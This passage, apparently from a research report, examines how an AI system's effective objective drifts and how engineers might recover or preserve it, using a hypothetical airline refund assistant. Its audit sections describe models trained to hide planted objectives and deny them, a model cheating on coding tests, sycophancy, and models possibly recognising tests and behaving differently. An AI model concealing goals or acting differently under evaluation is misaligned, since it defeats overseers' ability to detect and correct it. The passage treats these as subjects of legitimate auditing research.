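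Summaries can also help. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) describes a user whose tastes in food changed over 20 tasks. A regularly updated summary crossed out the preferences she had dropped and kept her standing limits on restaurant ratings and delivery times. A memory that searched past records did worse, often failing to retrieve the relevant entry. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), compaction barely changed how the strongest group of data-analysis agents worked, and it raised GPT-5.4's score on one benchmark by 6.4 points. But among agents that tended to stop early, the share of long, repetitive runs rose from 11 to 23 percent. The damage therefore depends on the agent and the method, especially whether the method preserves exceptions and lets the agent return to the original text.

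### Simulated months and years of use

*Agent Drift* covers much longer periods, but only in simulation. Across 847 simulated workflows spanning 3 to 18 simulated months, the success rate was 87.3 percent in stable systems and 50.6 percent in drifting ones. The paper models how agents might behave and takes its correct answers from the simulation's own settings. Its figures follow from those assumptions and are not evidence that agents in use decline at that rate.

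The simulation also projects that regular summarising would cut drift by about half. This seems to conflict with the losses Zahn and Chana measured, but the two works measure different things. *Agent Drift* scores how consistently an agent behaves, and an agent can behave consistently even after forgetting an important constraint.

The other experiments are short. The trading agent got through thirty quarters, representing seven and a half years, in one session. The coding agents did twelve tasks, and the customer-service agent handled 100 simulated rounds, while a busy airline's assistant might handle more than that in a morning. None of these experiments followed a deployed agent for months. The closest they come to field evidence is a collection of user complaints, cited by Woolford and Suzuki, about agents that revive rejected approaches or stop following standing instructions after compaction.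 The complaints show that people encounter the problem in real work, but not how often. Most concern interrupted tasks rather than memories that agents have kept for a long time.

It is hard to say whether years of use would make the effects larger. A longer history gives an agent more chances to draw a bad lesson from one lucky refund, but it also gives users and operators more chances to correct it. Over several years, an airline would probably also replace the model, and the new model would read notes that the old one wrote for itself. Early stability is weak reassurance, since the customer-service simulation showed no trend in its first 50 rounds.

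## Can a lost objective be recovered from the system itself?

Suppose the airline has lost its old notes and chat transcripts, and the people who built the assistant have left. The assistant still runs, so engineers can question it, test it and take it apart. A running system is much better evidence of its effective objective than of what its designers originally wanted, and even the effective objective is hard to determine.

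### Why behaviour alone leaves several answers

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward an agent seems to pursue from its behaviour. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterised all the rewards for which a given way of behaving is the best possible. There is always more than one such reward, including a reward of zero for every outcome, which makes any behaviour as good as any other.

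Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward leaves the agent's preferences in the same order. More observation can remove some of the rest, provided the agent always acts optimally. Suppose the assistant offers vouchers instead of refunds, and vouchers are both cheaper for the airline and quicker to issue. It could be minimising cost or time. Engineers can test it on cases where the voucher is quicker but costs more, and if the assistant always acts optimally, its choice will show which of the two it is minimising.

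Real systems make mistakes, and this causes a worse problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the agent's errors and biases. An explanation fits the observed behaviour π if

p(R) = π

They prove that any reward fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Here are two explanations of the voucher offers:

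| Explanation | Value of refund | Value of voucher | Planner picks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to save cash, and is competent | 0 | 1 | the higher value | voucher |
| Wants to pay customers what they are owed, and gets every choice backwards | 1 | 0 | the lower value | voucher |

More test cases can't separate these explanations, because reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the behavior unchanged in every case. Most people would reject the second explanation as contrived and prefer the simpler one. But Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes an explanation, and found that reversing both parts adds almost nothing to that length. Some of the shortest explanations are also useless, such as that the agent wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. They argue that a realistic account, with real aims and particular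 mistakes, would be longer, though they offer this as a conjecture. The results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one that makes any chosen explanation short.

An engineer who only wants to predict the assistant's next offer can ignore the reversed explanation, because it makes the same predictions. But the difference matters when someone changes the system. If the assistant's objective is to save cash, a more capable model may get better at steering customers toward vouchers. If its objective is to pay people fairly and it is failing, the same upgrade should produce more refunds.

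To choose between explanations, people need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, or beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A common one is that the agent picks better options more often and makes its mistakes at random. This rules out the explanation that an assistant gets everything backwards, but it leads people to mistake systematic errors for preferences. If the assistant works from the false premise that strikes cancel the right to a refund, it will offer vouchers after every strike, and people using this assumption will conclude that it prefers vouchers.

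Engineers can often check for such errors. They can ask the assistant what a customer is owed, and if it answers correctly but still offers a voucher, ignorance probably doesn't explain the voucher. They can also inspect its prompts and tools. This evidence helps because the theorem covers an observer who knows only the agent's behaviour. Someone still has to judge what counts as a mistake.

### Removing and swapping parts

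The most direct way to find out whether a part of a system causes a behaviour is to run the system without it. A system with n parts has 2ⁿ combinations of parts, so engineers can't test them all unless the system is small. Removing one part at a time takes far fewer tests but can give the wrong answer, as it did in the earlier ranking example with three or four added signals.

Averaging over many combinations gives a more sensible answer. Engineers start with none of the parts, add them in a random order, and note how much the behaviour changes when each one goes in. They repeat this with other orders and average the results:

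share of a part = average of (behaviour just after adding it − behaviour just before)

Game theorists call this the Shapley value. In the example with four equal signals, the voucher overtakes the refund when the third signal is added, whichever it is. Each signal is third in a quarter of the orders, so each gets a quarter of the responsibility. A random sample of orders is usually enough to estimate the shares. For a prompt with 39 instructions, testing a thousand orders would take up to 39,000 runs and give each share to within a few percentage points. Because a language model's replies vary, the engineers would also need to repeat many of the runs. Even then, they would learn which parts cause the voucher offers but not why anyone added them.

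Removing a part can put the system in a state that never occurs in use. Cutting part of a prompt, for instance, may change the model's replies just because the prompt is shorter. Replacing the part with a neutral one avoids some of this, which is why Dabas and colleagues compared biased memories with neutral ones of similar length. Training is much harder to separate into parts. Nobody can remove one round of fine-tuning from a model that has since gone through five more, so developers have to retrain without it. OpenAI could trace the goblins to a reward partly because it still had the training responses and could score them again.

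### Inferring priorities from choices

Instead of looking for causes, engineers can measure the system's priorities. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asks language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and tests whether the choices fit a consistent utility function, which assigns each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes get higher ones. A model that prefers vouchers to refunds, refunds to a handover to staff, and a handover to vouchers has no such function. Since models don't always give the same answer, the method treats each utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

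P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Φ converts the result into a probability. If both variances are 0.5 and the refund's mean is 0.5 above the voucher's, the model will choose the refund about 69 percent of the time. If the refund's mean falls to 0.25 below the voucher's, the probability drops to about 40 percent. An operator could use these probabilities to track how a trade-off changes from one version of a system to the next.

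More capable models made more coherent choices, which the researchers interpret as a sign of emerging value systems. Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors become less consistent over longer stretches of reasoning and action. Both findings could be true despite the apparent conflict, because choosing between two short descriptions is very different from completing a long task. A model could show steady preferences in those choices and still act erratically during a long task.

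The fitted utilities are only useful if they are stable. To check this, the airline would need to reword the same choices, reverse the order of the options, and ask again in another language. If the results vary more between wordings than between last year's assistant and this year's, they can't reveal drift. The airline would also have to compare the assistant's stated choices with the settlements it actually makes, because the tools and ranking rules affect those too. The method covers only the outcomes that someone thought to list, so a list of settlements won't show whether the assistant has come to favour short conversations.

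### Audits of models with planted objectives

Nobody knows the true objective of an old system, so it is hard to tell whether an investigation has found it. Researchers get around this by planting an objective in a model and asking others to find it. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue high scores from the systems that grade AI answers, and to hide this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the trainers had done, and three found the objective. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with it. An airline that rents its model from another company has much the same access as the fourth team.

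A game with four teams can't show which tools work best, so for *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to audit and used an AI agent as the investigator. Each model is based on Llama 3.3 70B and has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with conversations that demonstrate it or with documents that describe it. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit the behaviour.

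The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. It ended with ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any of them was right. They ran each combination of model and tool 16 times. These are some of the results:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with automatically varied prompts | 58.0% |
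| Writing the user's next message, with automatically varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Completing a reply that the investigator has begun, with automatically varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of ready-made test conversations | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Chatting with it rarely revealed this, but when it had to write the user's messages, it generated users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator then tested how the model treated such users and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model. The airline could try the same technique to see what kinds of customers and complaints its assistant generates.

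More evidence didn't always help the investigator. When given the ready-made conversations, it asked about a third as many questions of its own. It found the tendency to agree with users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found a bias toward animal welfare in 37, down from 60. Pushing a model toward honesty often made it report faults it didn't have. A tool also detected signs of competitive programming in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the investigator still didn't ask about cheating.

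How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered at least as much as the choice of tool. Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3 percent for the easiest kind of model, which had learned the behaviour from documents, and 22.2 percent for the hardest, which had learned it from demonstrations and had stricter training against confessing. For the hardest kind, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. This is discouraging for the airline, whose assistant would have picked up its habits from examples of good conversations rather than documents about vouchers.

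The airline's case is easier in other ways. The models often admitted their hidden behaviour when asked, before they were trained not to. Nobody has trained the airline's assistant to hide anything, so asking it directly is worth trying, as long as someone checks the answer against its behaviour. Newer models should also investigate better than Haiku 4.5, which is well behind the best current models. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute some of the problem to how the agent used its tools, and they expect this to improve.

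The benchmark is also easier than real life in some ways. Someone deliberately planted a distinct behaviour in each model, and the investigator knows there is something to find. The scoring ignores up to nine wrong guesses, but the airline would have to investigate each one. Preferences that build up over years may be weaker and more spread out, and they may overlap. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours that emerge more diffusely may be harder to find.

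### Comparing a model with its earlier self

An operator who still has an old version of the model can ask the narrower question of what has changed since then. Minder and colleagues gave a model the same text, unrelated to the fine-tuning, before and after fine-tuning and subtracted one set of activations from the other. Even on the first few words, the difference contained information about the fine-tuning data. When they amplified this difference and added it to the model's activations, the model produced text resembling that data. An AI agent with this evidence identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only question the models.

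The method is weaker when developers mix ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, because most of the trace disappears. Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace comes from training a model too heavily on one narrow subject. Companies often train on mixed data, so a real product may show much less of the trace than these test models did.

Operators without access to both sets of weights can still compare answers by giving both versions the same few thousand complaints and having a language model describe how the replies differ. The title of a 2026 paper by Kempf and colleagues, *Simple LLM baselines are competitive for model diffing*, suggests that such methods do fairly well against more elaborate ones. For the airline, this could reveal that replies have become shorter and mention vouchers sooner, even if no one had guessed it.

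Comparing the current system with an older version can only show drift that happened after the older version was saved. If the airline's oldest saved version is a year old and the drift began three years ago, that version may differ very little from the current one.

### Comparing the system with its intended design

Software engineers have a method that starts with the intention, or at least someone's best guess at it. Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan (1995), in *Software Reflexion Models*, observed that engineers' diagrams of a system are almost always inaccurate about its code. Their technique uses the inaccurate diagram as a tool:

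1. An engineer draws the main parts of the system, with arrows for the connections that should exist.
2. A program extracts the actual connections from the code, such as which functions call which.
3. The engineer assigns each piece of code to a part of the diagram.
4. The program marks where the two agree, where the code has a connection that the diagram lacks (a divergence), and where the diagram has one that the code lacks (an absence).

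In one example, a compiler's diagram showed no connection between the code generator and the symbol table, but the program found two calls between them. The engineer then has to find out whether the diagram or the code is wrong. *The Software Reflexion Model Technique* (Murphy, 1996) explains that engineers can start with a rough assignment, refine it over several rounds and stop when they know enough for the task. They can also limit the work to the parts they care about. The Software Practices Lab's *Reflexion Models* reports that a Microsoft developer used the technique in an experimental reengineering of Excel.

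This suits a system whose purpose people have half forgotten, because a wrong guess still produces useful questions. An engineer at the airline might draw an arrow from the refund rules to the assistant's answer, but none from the marketing department's customer scores. If the program finds that the scores do feed into the answer, the engineer has a specific connection to ask about.

In an AI system, though, a connection in the code may have no effect. The drifted reader in Cao and colleagues' experiments still received the retrieved passages but often did not use them. A program that extracts calls from the code would still report that the code matched the diagram. To find which connections affect the output, engineers would have to change each input and check whether the output changes, as Cao and colleagues did by swapping the passages. A diagram drawn this way would show what influences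 an answer, but not which aim takes priority when two conflict.

### Recovering missing trace links

Old requirements sometimes survive without any record of which code, prompt or test serves them. Language models can help restore these trace links if both the requirement and the part of the system that serves it survive in writing. A search finds parts of the system whose wording resembles the requirement, and the model judges whether each one serves the requirement.

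High accuracy on such judgements can be misleading, because nearly all possible pairs are unrelated. Suppose the airline has 1,000 requirements and 500 files, which makes 500,000 pairs, and 2,000 of these are real links. A model that judges 99 percent of pairs correctly would find 1,980 of the real links but also report 4,980 false ones, so only 28 percent of its reported links would be real. Searching first reduces the number of false links, but it can miss real ones where the wording differs, such as a rule about "reimbursement" and a function called "manual_handover".

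The airline can test the method by hiding links it already knows about and counting how many the model recovers. The result will probably be too favourable, since people tend to record the obvious links. A wrong link can do more harm than a missing one, because an engineer who finds no reason for an instruction may ask around, but one who finds a plausible false reason will probably stop looking.

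### What outside reviewers could establish

AI developers face a version of this problem with their most capable models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that its models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. The argument draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, how these models were trained, and an assessment of the models themselves. Most of this evidence depends on knowing the models' history, so a company that had lost its training records would have to rely almost entirely on the assessment.

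Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

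The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the evidence supported Anthropic's conclusions, but they could not test the models to find out what goals the models pursued. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

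One reason for their caution is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed with the company mainly about how sensitive its alignment assessment was, partly because the model might recognise tests. Anthropic's August report also lists the possibility that models do so more often than the company believes. The airline's assistant has probably never had a reason to behave better when tested, but its engineers would still be wise to test it with realistic complaints.

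Greater access doesn't remove all the difficulty. METR's evaluators saw much more internal evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative, so readers can't check it. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it.

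Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on them. An auditor of the airline's assistant would have a more modest task, but would also need cases that nobody had used to train or adjust the assistant. Someone at the airline would then have to say which customers in those cases should have received refunds.

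## Which practices slow the loss, and what do they cost?

Tests can show what an old system does, but the reasons behind it are much easier to write down while somebody still knows them. Software teams and AI developers have several ways to record those reasons and to check that a system still matches the record. All of them need upkeep, and an outdated record can be worse than none because people may trust it.

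### Trace links

*Do developers benefit from requirements traceability* (Mäder and Egyed, 2015) tested whether trace links help people change unfamiliar software. 71 participants did real maintenance tasks from two existing projects, a scheduling program and a healthcare system, with trace links supplied for half of the tasks. With the links, participants worked 24 percent faster on average and produced 50 percent more correct solutions. An increase from four correct tasks in ten to six, for example, would be a 50 percent improvement.

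Participants sketched their solutions on paper, so that the results would depend on solving the problem and not on programming skill. They therefore couldn't run their code, which is how programmers often discover what they missed, such as an overlooked file, so links might help less in ordinary work. *The benefits of traceability during software implementation* (Mäder, 2015) also describes a follow-up on medium-sized and large open-source projects, which found a significant relationship between how well links supported the work on a component and how many defects the component had. Teams that keep good links are probably careful in other ways too, which could explain some of this relationship.

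The cost of keeping links current is much less clear. *The Impact of Traceability on Software Maintenance and Evolution* (2021), a survey of the research, lists predicting costs and returns among the main challenges. One study it covers found that more detailed links made it easier to work out what a change would affect, but took more effort to maintain.

Suppose a developer spends two hours of a five-hour change working out what to alter. If links reduce those two hours by 24 percent, they save about half an hour, so they save time overall only if maintaining them takes less than that per change. Where mistakes have serious consequences, the gain in correctness could justify much more upkeep.

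In the airline's assistant, a coarse link might connect the legal duty to refund cancelled flights with the whole system prompt. That link would stay valid after almost any edit, but it would give an engineer little information. A link to the exact sentence would be more useful, but someone would have to check it whenever the prompt changed. It seems sensible to keep precise links only for the few requirements where a mistake would be serious. The model's weights contain no sentence to link to. Google builds most of its search ranking signals so that engineers can inspect them, which keeps the ranking traceable, but a company that rents a language model can't do that.

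### Records of reasons

A link shows that a prompt line serves a requirement, but not why anyone wanted the requirement. Nancy Leveson, who works on the safety of complex systems such as aircraft, built a whole form of specification around that question. In an intent specification, which she described in 2000, each level explains why the level below it is as it is. For the airline, the levels might look like this:

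1. Purpose: customers promptly get what the airline owes them.
2. Principles: the written refund rules override anything the model learned in training.
3. Behaviour seen from outside: after a cancellation, the assistant explains the refund before it mentions a voucher.
4. Design: a retriever finds the current rules, and a reader answers from them.
5. Implementation: the actual prompts, code and model.

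An engineer can look one level up to see why the reader exists, or look down from a principle to see what depends on it before changing it. Designers also record their assumptions. If the engineers of the telephone switch had written down that a subscriber's phone stays in one place, they could have looked up everything that relied on this when mobile phones arrived.

Leveson demonstrated the method on a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. This shows that people can write such a specification for a real, complicated system, but not that a system with one keeps its purpose better than a similar system without one. Maintaining five linked levels is also a lot of work, which makes more sense for an aircraft than for a prompt that someone edits every week.

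Architecture decision records are a lighter alternative, which the programmer Michael Nygard popularised in 2011. The team writes a page or two for each important decision, giving the circumstances, the choice, its status and its consequences, and keeps it with the code. If the team later changes its mind, it writes a new record and marks the old one as superseded, so the history survives. The airline could adapt the format for an added reward signal:

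| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | From 12 May, fine-tuning includes a reward for customers' ratings, with a weight of 0.15. |
| Purpose | Customers sent 310 complaints about curt replies last quarter, although most settlements were correct. |
| Expected effect | Friendlier wording. The share of refund cases that end in a voucher should stay the same. |
| Owner | The head of customer care, or whoever takes over that job. |
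| Test | Run 2,000 refund cases with and without the reward, alongside all other pending changes. Stop if the voucher share rises by more than 3 points. |
| Condition for removal | Complaints about tone stay under 50 a quarter in a version trained without the reward. |

The expected effect is probably the most useful line for detecting drift. If vouchers become more common two years later, an engineer can see that the airline did not intend this when it added the reward. The engineer can also use the condition for removal to see when it is safe to stop using the reward; people rarely know this about the instructions in Chakrabarti's study. Listing the model versions trained with the reward would also help, because dropping a reward doesn't undo what a model has already learned from it.

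A rule in OpenAI's Model Spec is a good example of a known reason leading to a removal. The rule advised earlier models to show their work before answering hard calculations. In March, OpenAI explained in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that some rules make up for a model's limited intelligence, and that current models learn to show their work through reinforcement learning. The August update removed outdated guidance for models that predate reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). This rule was probably among the guidance removed.

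No experiment seems to have compared how well systems keep their purpose with and without decision records, so the evidence for them is mostly indirect. An entry like the one above might take half an hour to write, and nobody will reread most of them. The records also go out of date. In the project Storey described, one evening's work left a decision marked as accepted even though the code contradicted it. People may also record only their most respectable reasons. Facebook had both a public reason and a business reason for its 2018 ranking change, and a record of only the public one would have misled later engineers.

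### Checks that run when code changes

Someone has to remember to update links and records, and software can remind them. *Wait, wasn't that code here before?* (Tan, Wagner and Treude, 2023) describes an automatic check based on the method the same researchers had used to find outdated references in over a quarter of GitHub's thousand most popular projects. The check scans a project's documentation whenever someone submits a pull request, which is a proposed change for colleagues to review. If the change deletes a function that the documentation still mentions, the check flags the outdated mention while the programmer is still working on the change. This timing is valuable because programmers rarely come back to fix a comment they didn't update along with the code.

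The check uses almost no resources, but its false alarms take up people's attention, and it can't evaluate a sentence about what a tool is for.

A different check covers such sentences. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) mentions a project guide that includes a hash of its source. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, so it changes when the file does. The airline could store a hash of the refund tool's code next to the sentence "this tool exists to get customers the money they are owed". Any edit to the tool would flag the sentence for review. The hash doesn't show whether the sentence is still true, so a person or a language model has to read it each time, though most edits won't have affected it. If the flags come too often, people will start to approve the sentence without reading it.

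The same work also describes a code-review tool whose heading gave the wrong number of rules, and a guide that contained three inconsistent counts. A program can easily catch errors like these, but nobody had set one up to do so.

### Written specifications of behaviour

Some AI developers now publish long documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI released its Model Spec in 2024 and has since issued dated revisions with a public changelog. Each rule has one of five levels of authority, and when two rules at different levels conflict, the higher one applies. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and people from several departments approve the final text.

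The Model Spec also contains a commitment to optimise responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. This helps against objective drift because it names the objectives a commercial system is most likely to drift toward. If the airline had written that the assistant must not save money by withholding refunds, an employee who noticed the vouchers could have pointed to a clear violation.

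Anthropic's equivalent for Claude used to be a list of separate principles. The January 2026 version, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues' *Claude's Constitution*, mostly explains the reasons behind the behaviour Anthropic wants. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic calls the document the final authority, says all other training and instructions should be consistent with it, and promises to keep the public version up to date. Claude uses the document to produce training data for future models, so the text directly shapes those models, and a mistake in it could too.

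These documents leave out much of what accumulates in a deployed product. OpenAI notes that the Model Spec describes the model and not the whole product, which also includes memory, custom instructions and monitoring. OpenAI also tries to write the spec for behaviour up to three months ahead, so a mismatch between the spec and the model may only mean that training hasn't caught up. A company like the airline would need its own document covering its prompts, tools and ranking rules. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* leaves open whether companies that deploy other developers' models should publish such a document, but the airline's engineers could test their system against one even if it were unpublished.

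OpenAI tests its models with 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). Another model grades each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent. With so few cases, the two-point fall could easily be chance. The test has fewer than three conversations per clause, so it can show a broad trend but not whether a model has started to treat a particular clause differently. The conversations are also simple and everyday, without images or agents.

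Older models may score lower partly because the Model Spec changed after OpenAI trained them. To separate drift in the models from revisions to the Spec, a developer would have to grade every model version twice, once against a single fixed edition and once against the current one.

Anthropic focuses its tests on 40 areas where following the constitution means acting differently from a generally well-behaved model, according to hugobowne's notes in *Constitutional Adherence*. An investigator model generates situations that force a choice between the two. This is a good way to find out whether the constitution itself has had any effect. Claude Opus 5 scored particularly high when Anthropic released it in July 2026. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported that Claude Sonnet 5 followed the constitution better than its predecessor, but that its outputs also mentioned being tested significantly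 more often, which makes the better score harder to interpret.

In an outside check, *SpecEval*, Ahmed et al. (2026) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements, using each developer's own model as the judge, and found inconsistencies of up to 20 percent. The 2025 version of *SpecEval* gives average scores of 84 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 79 percent for GPT-4.1, both now old.

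### Contradictions in the text

A model can't comply fully if two rules require opposite things. Researchers have looked for such conflicts in two ways. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for them in models' behaviour. They generated over 410,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will definitely cut costs by half, without any caveats. Twelve models answered the requests. One of them, Claude 4 Opus, also wrote a scale for each request, running from 0 for answers that strongly opposed a value to 6 for answers that strongly favoured it, and an automated step then placed all twelve answers on that scale. The measure of disagreement was

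disagreement = the larger of SD(scores for value 1) and SD(scores for value 2)

where SD is the standard deviation across models. In a random sample of requests, all five OpenAI models fell short of the Model Spec in 1.1 percent of cases. Where those models disagreed strongly, the figure was 5.1 percent. If very different answers all fall short, the rules may not allow any good answer. The result depends on judgement, though. Three models acted as judges of compliance, and each pair agreed only about 70 percent of the time, often because they interpreted the same wording differently.

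Disagreement between models is only indirect evidence that a specification contradicts itself. It may come from differences in training, and it won't reveal a contradiction that every model settles in the same way. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) therefore examined the text of the Model Spec's August 2026 edition. They split it into 405 rules and grouped related rules with the same level of authority, since the levels already settle conflicts between rules at different levels. They then had Claude Opus 5 look for pairs of rules that no response could satisfy together. For each pair, the model had to give a concrete situation, explain why both rules applied, and show that nothing in the surrounding text resolved the conflict.

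This produced 13 candidate conflicts, and two human reviewers confirmed five. In one of the five, a developer wants only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", which another program will read. One rule is to translate without comment, but another is to point out false premises. The August update had just clarified how models should handle false premises. It's unclear whether that edit created the conflict or left an old one in place, but a sensible revision could clash with a rule in a distant section.

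Contradictions in a specification matter for drift because training then determines how a model makes the trade-off. One model may translate a text without comment and its successor may add a correction, even though the specification hasn't changed. OpenAI responded positively to the report and began internal discussions.

The whole search cost \$55.62, and requiring evidence accounted for most of the improvement. When Xie and colleagues let the model report conflicts in the same groups of rules without requiring evidence, only three of its 221 reports were correct. When they gave it the entire document and asked for contradictions, none of its 25 reports was correct. The method considers only pairs of rules, and nobody knows how many conflicts it missed. But a prompt with 39 instructions has only 741 pairs, so the airline could run a similar check whenever it added an instruction.

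### Tests that can block a release

The GPT-4o update combined changes that had each looked beneficial, but together they made the model flatter people. OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. Tests for these problems have to run on the exact combination of changes that will go live, because each of the three signals in the earlier ranking example would have passed alone.

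The combination includes settings outside the model. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI deliberately shortened two of the thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT and unintentionally lowered a third, called Extended. It restored Extended on February 4. A test of the model alone could not have caught the mistake, because the model had not changed.

Comparing each release only with the one before it can also miss gradual drift. If the airline blocks a release only when the share of vouchers in its refund cases rises by more than 2 points, ten releases could each pass and together raise the share by 20 points. Small changes are also hard to measure, because with 500 cases and a voucher share of about 20 percent, chance alone can move the difference between two versions by about 5 points. The airline should therefore also compare each release with a fixed early version, where a total rise of 20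 points would be obvious. It needs only the saved answers from that version, but it must grade old and new answers the same way. If managers later decide to offer more vouchers, someone has to update the baseline and record why, or staff will learn to ignore the test.

Some problems appear only in use. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini that was meant to improve the length of replies. It did so less than a week after deployment, because its monitoring had detected more flagged content. Monitoring worked here because OpenAI already measured flagged content, and the amount rose. The airline would have no such measure for customers who were satisfied with vouchers.

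Tests also become outdated. The policy behind them changes, so Guo and Wolfe expect to revise their test conversations along with the Model Spec. Developers may train on cases that resemble a test until a good score means little, as happened with blackmail tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The product may gain tools or memory that the old cases don't cover. Someone has to review the cases regularly, and this is probably the most work in having a good set of tests, since running them takes little effort by comparison.

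A wrong test can even create a requirement that nobody had. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) describes coding agents that rebuilt existing apps from captured examples of their behaviour. One app had an animated counter, and a screenshot taken mid-animation showed "104+". The agent wrote "104+" into the new app as permanent text instead of building a counter. This is one of only a few such cases, and they may share a cause. But an agent that has the test without the reason for it can't be expected to know which details matter, and a developer who inherits the test in five years may not know either.

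### Whether instruction files help

Files of standing instructions for coding agents are supposed to preserve a project's conventions and reasons. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they improve the agents' work, using four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such files and 300 tasks from an existing benchmark of projects without them. On the 138 tasks, compared with having no file, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percent on average, and files written by a language model lowered it by 2 percent. Neither change was statistically significant, though the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Generated files also raised the cost of the work by 20 percent or more, partly because the agents explored and tested more.

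*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found no measurable effect on correctness either, in 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks. Claude Code passed 55.6 percent of runs with the context file always in view and 53.3 percent without it, while Codex passed 56.9 percent with it and 58.8 percent without it. The study could have missed a fairly large effect, since Khatri estimates that it had only a 57 percent chance of detecting a difference of 30 points. In the near misses, the agents mostly failed because of engineering mistakes that no fact from the file would have prevented.

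One of Khatri's three projects had a file with a warning that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.44 times per task instead of 3.67, and the work took about a quarter less time. The comparison covers only a handful of tasks, and Khatri calls it exploratory, but it suggests that a good instruction gives the agent a fact it could not easily have guessed from the code.

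These experiments measure whether code passes tests, not whether an agent respects a project's priorities. An instruction never to store customers' passport numbers could be essential and still not affect any test. More relevant here, the agents in Gloaguen and colleagues' study generally followed their instructions. If agents do this, they will follow obsolete instructions too, and an old file can steer them toward something their developers no longer want.

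This makes pruning worthwhile, and switching to a new model is a good time to do it. According to guidance quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, prompts written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5, and developers should consider removing old instructions if the model does better without them. The airline could test its prompt with each group of instructions removed, as long as its tests also covered the rare cases that some instructions exist for. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that human-written files include only requirements missing from the project's ordinary documentation.

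### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act will soon require some of these records. Under Annex IV, the provider of a high-risk system must document its intended purpose, its key design choices with the reasons and assumptions behind them, and "what the system is designed to optimise for". The provider must also keep the file up to date and describe relevant changes over the system's life. These records cover the stated objective, so a provider could describe it accurately even after the effective objective had changed, although the Act's separate testing and monitoring duties might reveal the difference.

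Providers must also repeat the official assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". A change counts as substantial if the first assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The rule is hard to apply to accretion, because twenty small changes may add up to a different system although none of them clearly qualifies.

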